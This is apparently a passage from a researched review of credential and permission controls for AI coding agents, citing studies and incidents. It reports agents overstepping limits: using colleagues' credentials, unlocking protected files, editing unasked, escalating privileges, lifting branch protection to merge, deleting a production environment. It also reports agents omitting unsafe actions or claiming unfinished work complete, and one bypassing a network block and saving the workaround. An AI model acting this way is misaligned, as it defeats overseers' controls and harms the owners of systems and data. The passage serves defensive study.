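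*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that runs each tool server in a separate container from the agent. The platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually the tool server's, so the agent can use a database without seeing the password. Each agent also gets its own network identity, which the platform deletes when the agent stops. Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company that makes Agyn, conclude that even a compromised model could not leak credentials or access unauthorised services. They compare Agyn's features with those of its competitors but report no attempts to attack it. Even without a leak, an agent can still delete records through the tool server if the password allows it, unless the server offers only read-only tools, as in Podala Narasimha's design.

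In November 2026 AWS released a preview of a similar service for programs that run on AWS and connect to outside systems such as Snowflake or Salesforce. According to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場*, the broker stores the original credentials and gives the program only short-lived tokens if the outside system uses OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with" pages. The broker can also supply API keys, but ITmedia describes no such protection for them. The user approves access once, and the broker renews the tokens in the background, so a long task can continue without another approval. An agent acting for a particular user has only that user's permissions, which again helps little if the user can delete everything.

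### When nobody knows what the task needs

The main objection to narrow credentials is that a developer often can't say in advance what access a task will require. An agent investigating a bill may need to check storage, then a database, then a network setting. If the role is too narrow, the agent keeps stopping, and the developer may switch to a broad role to get the work done.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses GitHub to illustrate the problem. An older type of access token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, and a token for that repository alone would be enough. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. The request after that might concern a different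 repository.

Several existing systems change permissions during a task. Parkinson and colleagues describe Progent, which narrows an agent's permissions automatically and widens them only with approval. They also describe commercial products that grant extra access for a limited time. GitHub can issue one-hour tokens for named repositories and permissions. The proposal by Parkinson and colleagues adds a price, so that the agent can compare the access its different plans would need.

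Under this scheme, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more within limits set by its owner. Each extra permission has a weight, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and the agent uses up part of its budget for every minute it holds the permission. Stronger permissions expire sooner, with reads lasting at most 60 minutes and writes at most 20. When a permission expires or the budget runs out, the system that issues credentials revokes the extra access, whether or not the agent cooperates.

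The price also rises as the session gets closer to a combination much like Willison's lethal trifecta: untrusted material, sensitive data and a way to change or send things outside. If a session has a fraction φ of these three properties, the system multiplies the price by 1/(1 − φ). The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third. The session keeps a property after the permission ends, because what the agent read may still be in its context.

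In the worked example, an agent that has been reading untrusted public issues has to fix a build in a public repository. The rate for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds the second property, so the rate for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. The agent reads for six minutes, then adds write access for another six and gives both permissions back. Because write access was a second request, the rate for those last six minutes is slightly higher, at 14, and the total is 93 units. If the agent had requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 240.

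The budget also limits extra read access. It holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so an agent can use at most 900 in an hour. Unless the owner adds to the budget, the agent can't hold extra read access to more than 15 repositories for that whole hour.

In a second example, the agent encounters a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small to add another. A fixed rule then blocks it from publishing anything, because the session has already combined untrusted material with private data. That rule prevents the leak, while the budget only reduces how much private code the agent can read and for how long. A budget would protect the backups even less, since an agent could delete them all in the first minute of a 20-minute permission. Parkinson and colleagues accept this, and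 say that irreversible actions need a fixed prohibition or an approval each time.

The figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration, and nobody has yet tested whether models would respond to the prices. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since Parkinson and colleagues cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Those models did not see prices, and the proposed experiment would show whether prices change their choices. When the budget runs out, the scheme combines the pending requests into a single question for the user. In the second example that question covered 22 repositories, and people would still have to read it more carefully than they read most approval prompts.

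The objection is weaker for work like the storage question, where the developer doesn't know which services the agent will need to inspect but knows it only needs read access. A role that can list and describe everything would cover most such investigations, and the developer could add write access to one named resource when a task requires it. AWS already supports this approach, which doesn't require prices or budgets.

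### Broader credentials on the same machine

All of this assumes that the agent uses the narrow credential. Parkinson and colleagues call the corresponding assumption the most demanding in their proposal, because the system that issues credentials can't account for others that the agent finds elsewhere. A developer's laptop usually holds several. An agent that is refused access under its own role may look for another token, as one did in Anthropic's incident log. The software company PocketOS lost production data after an agent used an over-broad token.

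Running the agent in a virtual machine or a cloud session puts most of these credentials out of its reach. When that isn't practical, a company can limit the permissions of the developer's everyday role and move deletion rights to a separate role. AWS can require a second factor, such as a code from the developer's phone, before anyone takes on that role. An agent can't supply the code, but once the developer has opened a session, other programs on the machine may be able to use it too. Setting the session to last 15 minutes, the minimum, limits how long they can do so. The company can then block every other role in the account from deleting data in the backup bucket.

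Credentials for other systems need their own limits. An agent can use a database password from a configuration file without AWS checking a role, and it can use a GitHub token to change the code that the company will deploy next. If the deployment system has its own AWS role that can delete backups, a change to that code could delete them without the agent using an AWS credential.

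## Telling the agent's actions from the developer's

Giving an agent its own narrow role stops it from deleting backups that the developer is allowed to delete. Without such a role, the agent and the developer share a credential. If the backups are deleted, the log shows the developer's role, whether the developer or the agent chose to delete them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that an agent's action under a person's credential looks the same as the person's own in every later log.

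A shared credential causes two problems. The target system can't apply a stricter rule to the agent, because any rule that stops the agent also stops the developer. It also can't record which of them decided on an action, which matters when a company investigates an accident or has to show an auditor that a second person checked a change. AWS has a partial remedy for the first problem, and a study of a London startup shows how serious the second can become.

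### Two markers from the hosted servers

The MCP servers that AWS hosts add two markers to each request they forward from an agent. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any of these servers. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the general server or `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the Kubernetes one. According to AWS, callers can't forge the markers because AWS adds them inside its own service.

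Suppose the developer's role allows every action in S3, and an administrator adds a statement that denies `s3:DeleteObject` and `s3:DeleteBucket` if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. When the agent asks the hosted server to delete the backups, the request reaches S3 with the marker set to true. S3 refuses it because a denial overrides any permission. When the developer types the same deletion in a terminal, the request doesn't have the marker, so the denial doesn't apply and the role's permission lets the deletion through.

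AWS's example policy also contains a statement allowing people to list buckets and read files. It doesn't allow deletion, so the developer's right to delete has to come from another policy.

Administrators can also deny every action that comes through a hosted server, or restrict cluster operations to the Kubernetes server. AWS's March 2026 example of the second rule denies cluster operations whenever the server's name doesn't equal that of the Kubernetes server. In AWS policies, a "not equal" test also succeeds when the request has no server name, so this rule would block developers who aren't using an MCP server. Goodman's April version applies only to requests that came through a hosted server, so it doesn't block the developers' own requests.

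The AWS server used to have its own permissions, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, and administrators could block the server by denying them. These permissions no longer have any effect in AWS, so denying them no longer blocks the server. Companies that restricted the server early should check whether their policies still rely on these denials.

The markers identify the route a request took, which doesn't always show who wanted it. If the developer tells the agent to delete the 2023 backups, S3 still refuses the request, and the developer has to run the command personally. Goodman suggests that a company might allow agents to read, require approval when they write and forbid them to delete. An AWS policy can use the markers to apply the first and last of these rules, but it can only allow or refuse a request, so approval has to happen elsewhere, such as in the harness.

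### What the log entries contain

AWS's CloudTrail service records activity in an account. In a sample entry from AWS, an agent has read a file in S3 through the hosted server. The entry names the role, DeveloperRole, and the developer's session, as it would if the developer had read the file directly. But the fields for the invoking service, source address and client software all contain `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`, so an investigator can search for that name to find everything that came through the server. The company must first turn on logging for data events, the AWS category that includes these requests.

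The agent's call to the MCP server has its own log entry, which includes the tool's name, an exact copy of the request's parameters and a session identifier, according to AWS. If the agent connected through the browser sign-in, the log also identifies the application the developer approved. AWS adds a marker for that sign-in to later requests, so an administrator can trace them to one approval. Administrators can also restrict the sign-in to applications they have vetted.

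These CloudTrail entries can show that a deletion reached S3 through a particular server and under a particular role. They don't contain the developer's question, the approval prompt or the answer to it, because those stay in the harness. An investigator with only CloudTrail can't tell whether the developer asked for the deletion.

### Tags from a self-run server

An MCP server that a company runs itself doesn't add the markers, so its code has to attach labels, called session tags, to the temporary credentials it requests. In AWS's example, the server sets a tag called `AccessType` to `AI`, and a policy denies deletions to any session with that tag. The server can also send a session policy in the same credential request.

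Tags are less reliable than the markers. The server's own code sets the tags, so the company has to trust that nobody has changed that code, and on a laptop the developer or the agent may be able to edit it. The denial also depends on the tag, so if an outdated copy of the server leaves it out, S3 will treat that copy's deletions as ordinary ones.

Tags also make the log harder to use, because they appear in the entry for the credential request and an investigator has to match that entry's session name to later actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends giving agent roles recognisable names, such as ones that start with `agent-role-`, and searching for those names first.

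Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from AWS, labels its requests differently, by adding identifying text to those it makes through the AWS command line. AWS News' *Controlling AWS API Calls from Amazon Q Developer* (2025) describes how policies can check for that text. This covers the direct path and is useful for sorting a log. But the label is too weak to protect the backups, because the caller supplies the text, and AWS warns customers not to rely on this field to keep out unauthorised requests.

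| How to identify the agent | Who adds it | Can the caller change it? | Does it cover shell commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's two markers | The hosted MCP server | No | No |
| Session tags | The company's own MCP server | Yes, by editing the server's code | No |
| Amazon Q's identifying text | The assistant | Yes | Yes |
| A separate role for the agent | An administrator | Only by using another credential | Yes, if the command uses that role |

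### When the agent uses the shell

AWS states that its markers are absent when an agent runs a shell command or a script that contacts AWS directly. The policy in the example stops the agent from deleting the backups through the hosted server, but not from deleting them with the AWS command-line tool under the same role. The agent may choose the command line for the job without trying to avoid the rule.

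AWS reasonably calls this a scope boundary, because the markers work as designed. But coding agents such as Claude Code and Kiro come with a shell, so on a developer's laptop the markers leave out much of what an agent does. AWS advises companies to cover the direct path with narrow roles, permissions boundaries and organisation-wide policies.

When an agent and a developer share a role, those limits apply to the developer too. A company that wants to reserve deletion for its developers therefore has to give the agents a separate role or remove the agents' shell access. AWS's guidance on separate permissions adds an organisation-wide rule that prevents any role tagged as an agent's from assuming a role tagged for people, but the rule doesn't affect commands that use the developer's open session.

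### Approvals at Bashi AI

Code hosts such as GitHub have the same problem with shared accounts. This also affects cloud systems, because merging a change can start a deployment. Many companies control merges through separation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change may not be the only one who approves it. GitHub can enforce this rule with branch protection, which blocks a pull request from merging until a different account has approved it, but this works only if each account represents one person.

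In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined what happened to this control at Bashi AI, a startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji is its technical lead and works with two other engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects customer data and controls changes to its systems. SOC 2 doesn't require a second reviewer, but Bashi AI had chosen approval by someone other than the author as its evidence for the audit.

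Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. They all used Manji's GitHub account, which could also change the branch protection.

The study covers the 786 pull requests that the company merged from 21 July to 16 October 2026. Manji linked 657 of them (83.6%) to agents, either through explicit markers or because the lead's account had opened them. To find out who had submitted the approvals and run the merges, Manji searched the saved transcripts of agent sessions for approval and merge commands and matched them to GitHub's records. In a hand check of 30 matches, 29 were correct.

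From 28 September, when the team began working under the approval rule, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, not counting automatic dependency updates. Agent sessions submitted all 86 approvals, most of them through a script that first confirmed that every check had passed on the exact version under review. Agents also ran nearly all of the account's 317 merges.

From 3 October, the company kept the rule on without exceptions. All 263 merges into the main branch after that date had a valid approval from a second account and a passing test, as the table shows.

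| Only valid approval came from | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | The lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's account, submitted by an agent | An engineer's | 71 |

The 71 merges in the last row are 27% of the total. That share understates how much the company relied on agents to submit approvals, because the lead's account can't approve pull requests that it opened. Engineers opened only 78 of the 263 merged pull requests, and for 71 of those (91%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted.

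In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also had markers showing that an agent had worked on it. In these cases, one agent had helped build the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record looked like one colleague checking another's work. By the cutoff date, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production.

Manji says these figures do not show 71 missing human decisions. Sometimes Manji had made the decision and a session passed it on. At other times Manji left the decision to a session that had been told to review the change critically. Both produced the same entry on GitHub, and Manji kept no separate note, so nobody can now tell which was which. Separation of duties depends on that difference. The control worked as intended if Manji had read every change, but no second person was involved if the sessions decided alone.

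Careless approval by people would not show up in these records either. But a person who approves without reading has at least accepted responsibility for the decision, while after an approval through a shared account it may be unclear whether anyone has.

### Agents that could suspend the rule

The lead's account could open, approve and merge pull requests, and change the rule that governed them. Agent sessions used all of these permissions. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later.

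From 30 September, scripts repeatedly lifted enforcement just before a merge and restored it just after, under a recorded emergency procedure. Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 merges into the main and production branches lacked the evidence the rule was supposed to guarantee. Thirteen received an approval afterwards and four never did. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session.

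Much of this was part of how the team worked at the time, and the agents were not necessarily disobeying anyone. But a rule can't reliably limit an agent that can switch it off. The rule then holds only as long as the agent's instructions and judgment do, and it was supposed to be a safeguard in case those failed. Branch protection held for all 263 later merges into the main branch, but the sessions were still using an account that could suspend it.

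Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. In August, an agent merged two pull requests despite an explicit instruction to research and take no action. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections that the team had written for its agents. Technical mechanisms fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, and the other 35 were only text.

Agents also acted where the rule didn't apply. On 14 October, one agent took 58 seconds to merge seven pull requests into working branches, which the company had deliberately left unprotected. Six of the pull requests had approvals for an earlier version, and their tests had not yet started. The combined change then received a new approval and passed a test before it entered the main branch, so the agent broke no rule. But GitHub lists all seven merges under the technical lead's name.

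The company's log was not a reliable check on any of this. On 1 October a merge script read the wrong status and wrongly recorded four merges as having passed their tests. Agents had also helped write the log. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes this weakness of ordinary audit logs, in which the party whose behaviour is in question also writes and stores the evidence. The agent transcripts were more informative, but Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, so a company that waits for the annual audit will have lost most of them.

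### How much one company can show

Bashi AI is a startup with three engineers and one repository, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. The 27% reflects how this team divided its work. The figure would be near zero at a company where the technical lead personally approves changes, and nobody has measured how common either arrangement is.

Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with help from Claude. Manji also manages the two engineers who answered the survey. The company cannot release the code or the transcripts because they are confidential, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. But the findings are embarrassing for a company about to face an audit, so Manji probably did not exaggerate them. The counts of merges and approvals also come from GitHub's records, which a colleague could recheck.

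The transcripts came only from Manji's computer, so they can't rule out that agents also submitted some of the engineers' approvals. One engineer said that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews before the engineer checks their findings and decides what to post. Agents therefore contributed to more of the reviewing than the 71 merges suggest. The study didn't measure whether changes with agent-submitted approvals had more faults than others, so it shows a problem with approvals as evidence, but not how much harm resulted.

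### Identities and approvals

The first remedy is to give agents their own accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent a lasting identity tied to a named person who is responsible for it, and advises against letting agents borrow the credentials of the people they work for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for records of which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Separate accounts make it possible to record which agent did what. To record on whose behalf they acted, agents that a company hosts on AWS can use tokens that name both the agent and the user, so the agent never has to take on the user's identity.

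Products differ in how clearly they separate the agent's actions from the developer's. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), the coding agent Devin commits code under its own bot account when someone assigns it work by chat. Claude Code posts replies in review discussions under the user's GitHub account, and only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote them.

GitHub's own coding agent has a separate identity, which lets GitHub restrict who can approve its changes. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count toward them. Without this rule, a developer could have an agent write a change and then approve it as if it were a colleague's. The rule wouldn't have prevented the 71 merges at Bashi AI, where the approval came from a second account and it was unclear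 who had used it.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the required number. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval. In a repository that requires one approval, this setting allows a change to be merged without a second person. But the company using the setting has chosen this deliberately, and an auditor can see from the record that Copilot gave the approval.

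A separate account for the agent isn't enough, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to review them. Manji suggests listing only people in the code-owners file, which records who is responsible for which code. GitHub can then require an approval from someone on the list. Agents could still comment, open pull requests and merge approved ones, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule, and only people could change the protection settings. This works only if agents can't use a listed person's login, such as the one GitHub's command line stores on a laptop.

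Manji also recommends recording which agent session submitted each action and whose decision it was. This record is weak evidence if the agent can write it itself, so the decision has to come through a channel the agent can't use, such as an approval from an account that no agent can access.

Teams also need to agree on what an approval means. Just after the study period, one engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that a certain fix was made. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the pull requests were merged through the lead's account without the fix. Manji advises putting such conditions in a request for changes, which is not an approval.

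Most of these proposals are untested at Bashi AI. Three days after the study period ended, agents there were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity before the auditor arrived, and to disclose the approvals the agents had submitted.

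## What agents do when refused, and what limits cost

Whichever limit protects the backups, a refusal doesn't end the agent's session. The model receives the error and chooses its next request. If S3 refuses to delete the backups, the agent can stop and ask the developer, or do something permitted instead, such as listing the old files for the developer to delete. It can also retry until it runs out of time, or look for another credential that allows the deletion.

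Looking for other access is the dangerous response, because a narrow role can't stop a request signed with a broader credential from the same machine. The agent in Anthropic's incident log that searched for tokens after a login error did this.

### How often agents reach for other access

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested what three models do when a login fails. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and continued each one with another model playing the user and supplying the tool results. In one scenario, the user asked for a pull request, the service rejected the user's credential, and a nearby file held a valid credential belonging to a named colleague. The agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model.

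Those rates are probably too low, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. In one session where DeepSeek V4 Pro used the credential, the simulated user objected that the pull request had appeared under the colleague's name. The agent then used the colleague's account again to close the pull request.

The same models were far more likely to unlock a file. When the task required changing a read-only file, they got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The name on a credential shows that it belongs to someone else, whereas the read-only status of a file in the user's own project could be a leftover setting. But in one session GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as deliberate, then removed it as if making a routine repair and continued without asking.

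Another scenario closely resembles the storage bill question. The user asked only how and why questions, but the agent still edited files in 6 sessions with GPT-5.6 Terra, 15 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 31 with Kimi K3. Some of these edits changed only comments or documentation, so the rate of consequential edits is lower.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents respond to ordinary errors such as missing files, dead web pages and permission denials. Of 2,000 runs with such an error, 1,297 (64.9%) included at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity. Agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without an error, there was only one such action.

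Jha and colleagues define unsafe behavior broadly, including emailing strangers and reporting false results. Their permission tests are more relevant here. In 144 runs with GPT-5, they counted 66 cases in which the agent raised its own privileges. The test machine allowed this without a password, so an agent could have taken it as permitted. One agent that lacked permission to read a file exposed the file's contents and an unrelated OpenAI key it found in the environment variables.

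An agent that stops when blocked may later resume. In a small trial with Claude Code, an agent stopped at a network block and recorded what it had found. A setting that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal then restarted it. The agent got around the block and saved instructions for doing so where later sessions would read them.

Model developers report similar behaviour. According to OpenAI's system card, which Lim and Neo quote, GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep alive. For its later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the publicly deployed model uses tools, but it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. When Anthropic later investigated several security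 incidents, it found more serious recklessness than its earlier system cards had described.

*SNARE (2026)* reports unauthorised actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks over 10,000 runs. Its tasks were designed to provoke such actions, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work.

### One rules file at four boundaries

The cheapest response is to write a rule, for example that the agent must never use a credential it was not given for the task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested whether such rules control an agent or only advise it. Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file and switched off the agents' approval prompts. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent, here with a DeepSeek model) then worked in small projects that each contained one of four boundaries:

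- A service refuses the request, and its documentation mentions an older route marked "do not use".
- The agent's token doesn't work, a more powerful one lies in a file the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive administrative shortcut.
- Planted text tells the agent to send its token to another address.
- A project file recommends an invented software package.

For each boundary, Dhuri added one relevant rule to the file. At the first three boundaries, Dhuri could also place a gate between the agent and a mock service, a local imitation of a real one. The gate was a filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests, and it used no model. A third group of runs had a neutral file of similar length with no specific rules.

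| File | Gate | Runs with a forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| None | On | 3 of 45 |
| Rules file | On | 2 of 45 |
| Neutral file | Off | 7 of 45 |

All 5 attempts in the 90 gated runs came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 requests in those attempts. In the 7 ungated runs, the forbidden request reached the mock service, which refused it in 3.

Dhuri had also planned to run the agents with the gate off, both with the rules file and without any file. An error in the run script left the gate on, so the study can't show whether the file reduces the number of forbidden requests that get through. The attempts made with the gate on don't settle this either, because a study would need more than 600 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the attempt rate from about 7% to 3%.

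The neutral-file runs are a poor substitute for the missing runs because the gate's refusals revealed its presence, and in one project the gate removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it.

One behaviour did change with the file. At the second boundary, OpenCode used the token it had found to reach the service in 5 of 5 runs without a file, 4 of 5 with the neutral file, and none of 5 with the rules file. In one of the rules-file runs, it tried to use the token, but the gate blocked the request. If that attempt counts, the comparison is 5 of 5 without a file against 1 of 5 with the rules file, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 20. Dhuri compared many behaviours, so this result needs repeating.

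When the service refused a request at the first boundary, agents stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs, without the gate having to block them.

The rules file also lowered Codex's score on hidden tests for ordinary coding tasks from 99.0% to 67.7%, because Codex applied one rule to parts of the program where the task didn't call for it. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the work complete while failing more than half of the tests. Three other agents read the same file, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

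These results support enforcing any boundary that matters, but they don't show that written rules are useless. The gate blocked the listed requests whichever agent sent them and whatever the agent had read, but it would not have stopped a harmful request that Dhuri had left off the list. The file's effect depended on how each agent interpreted it.

### Written rules in larger tests

Lim and Neo provide better evidence on how well a written rule works. They repeated the read-only file scenario with a project instruction that forbade editing or unlocking such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro had bypassed the protection in about nine out of ten sessions without the instruction, but did so in none of 100 with it. Kimi K3 still bypassed the protection in 13. In one of those sessions, it called the rule a hard constraint, then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

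A rule that prevents nearly all violations is worth the minute it takes to write. But even with no violations in 100 sessions, the true violation rate could still be almost 4%, which is too high when a single violation could destroy the only copy of a company's backups.

Telling the agent what it may do also helps. *Overeager Coding Agents (2026)* introduced a benchmark of harmless tasks that an agent can finish without exceeding its authority. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents (2026)* reports results from about 7,500 runs on 500 scenarios. Removing the sentence that stated what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The developer with the storage bill should therefore add "don't change anything" to the question, even if the agent has a read-only role.

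Software can enforce some written rules. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a tool that turns a project's instructions into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with those checks, versus 67.0% when the rules appeared only in the prompt.

### What enforced limits cost

Enforced limits also interfere with legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Boundary-Bench, which adds security restrictions to an existing test of coding agents. The study ran 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on 89 command-line tasks. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three restriction levels.

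At the first level, the agent had administrator rights on the test machine and open network access. At the second, it ran as an ordinary user. The strictest level also limited file writes to certain folders and internet access to a fixed list of addresses.

At the strictest level, the success rates of all twelve agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The table shows five of the agents.

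| Agent | Success without limits | Success at the strictest level | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | 21% |

Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate and the largest rise in cost, from 52 cents to $1.39 a task. For most companies, the drop in success will matter more than the added cost, because a developer has to finish the failed tasks.

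Part of the loss was unavoidable because the strictest level made 7 of the 89 tasks impossible. Six required the agent to write to read-only folders, and one required a file from a blocked website. Davidovich and colleagues found a permitted solution to each of the other 82 tasks. On those, success fell by only 2.4 to 13.5 points.

### How the extra failures came about

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the runs on the 82 solvable tasks by how they ended. The figures below are averages over all 12 agents.

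| Outcome | No limits | Ordinary user | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the drop appeared when agents lost administrator rights, and the network and folder limits added less than two points. Agents almost never gave up early. About 59% of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time, and 37% were wrong solutions.

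The researchers also ran two of the tasks 100 times each with GPT-5.6 Luna to find out what caused the extra cost. The median cost roughly tripled on both. In 97% of cases the agent abandoned the blocked route and built a substitute, for example by compiling tools from source code. This worked as often as the normal route on one task, but on the other, success fell from 90% to 29%.

Finding a permitted route can therefore be slow and expensive. Asking the developer might often have been cheaper, but these agents ran unattended. They also received no explanation of the restrictions, only ordinary system errors. A company that tells its agents about the limits in advance might lose less than these figures suggest.

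A refused agent can also appear to succeed. In the task that needed a file from a blocked website, 13 runs passed the automatic check because the agent submitted the correct number, apparently from memory. An agent that can't read the storage bill might similarly give a plausible cause without checking it.

The extra cost was largely predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked at the strictest level. On the 50 tasks where it did, success fell by only 2 points and cost rose by about 14%. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, success fell by almost 16 points and cost rose to about 2.6 times its previous level. Before restricting an agent, a company can test whether its usual procedure still works under the new limits.

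Boundary-Bench restricted the network, files and local privileges, not cloud roles, so it is only indirect evidence about cloud credentials. The permitted internet addresses included those of AWS, so an agent with the developer's session could have deleted the backups even at the strictest level. But the same pattern probably applies to cloud roles. A read-only role should hinder the agent little when it only has to explain a bill, and much more when its usual procedure includes writing.

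### Refusals that say how to ask

The kind of error an agent receives seems to affect how long it persists. Davidovich and colleagues found that, at the strictest level, runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 network refusals, and one run had 171. By their estimate, 62% of network refusals came from repeat requests to a destination that had already refused one. They found no repeat attempts after errors that looked final, such as a read-only file system.

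Part of this difference arises because package installers often retry downloads without the model deciding to. But the network refusals consisted only of the web's standard "forbidden" code, 403. An agent can't tell from that code whether to retry, use another address or ask someone for access.

*CONTINUITY (2026)*, a design for agent security controls, separates final denials from those the agent can escalate. A forged signature leads to a final denial. If a request only lacks some proof, the system can ask the user to confirm a narrower action or ask a person to approve the exact action requested.

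*AC4A (2026)*, an access-control system for agents, returns an error that describes the access it denied. In Ask mode, the agent passes this description to the user and requests permission. In Skip mode, the agent suggests a way to avoid the resource or asks how to proceed. In a third mode, the agent works out the permissions it needs and waits for confirmation. The last mode, YOLO, adds the permissions automatically, and *AC4A* warns that this mode provides no security beyond a log.

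For the backups, a useful refusal message would say that the agent's role can't delete from this bucket and that retrying won't help. It would also tell the agent not to try other credentials and to give the developer the list of files and the reason for deleting them. S3 returns its own error, so the company would have to add this text in the harness or its own tool server.

The agent may still ignore such a message, because it is only a written instruction. Every refusal from Dhuri's gate named the gate as its source, yet in one run OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests, including one with an administrator's token from a backup file. The company therefore still has to keep stronger credentials out of the agent's reach. None of these studies compared a bare refusal with one that explains how to ask for access, although the experiment would be cheap to run with a gate like Dhuri's.

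## Production losses and the limits that were missing

In most tests of agents, forbidden requests go to a mock service, so nobody loses anything. Between December 2025 and October 2026, several companies and developers lost working systems or data, and they or the press linked the losses to AI agents. The public accounts usually make clear which limits were in place, but many come from people with a stake in who is blamed.

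### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS service that customers use to analyse their spending, stopped working in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report on the outage. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes.

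The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Two gates could have stopped the agent. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, although users can configure which actions it may take. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the newspaper reported that these engineers did not need that approval.

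The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls it brief and gives no duration. In its public reply, Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts and lists the date as approximate.

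These explanations are compatible. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also reports that the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But if broad roles rely on human judgment, as Goodman argues, the role was misconfigured partly because an agent was using it.

The companies also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected a part of Amazon outside AWS, but Amazon doesn't explain the difference in its public reply.

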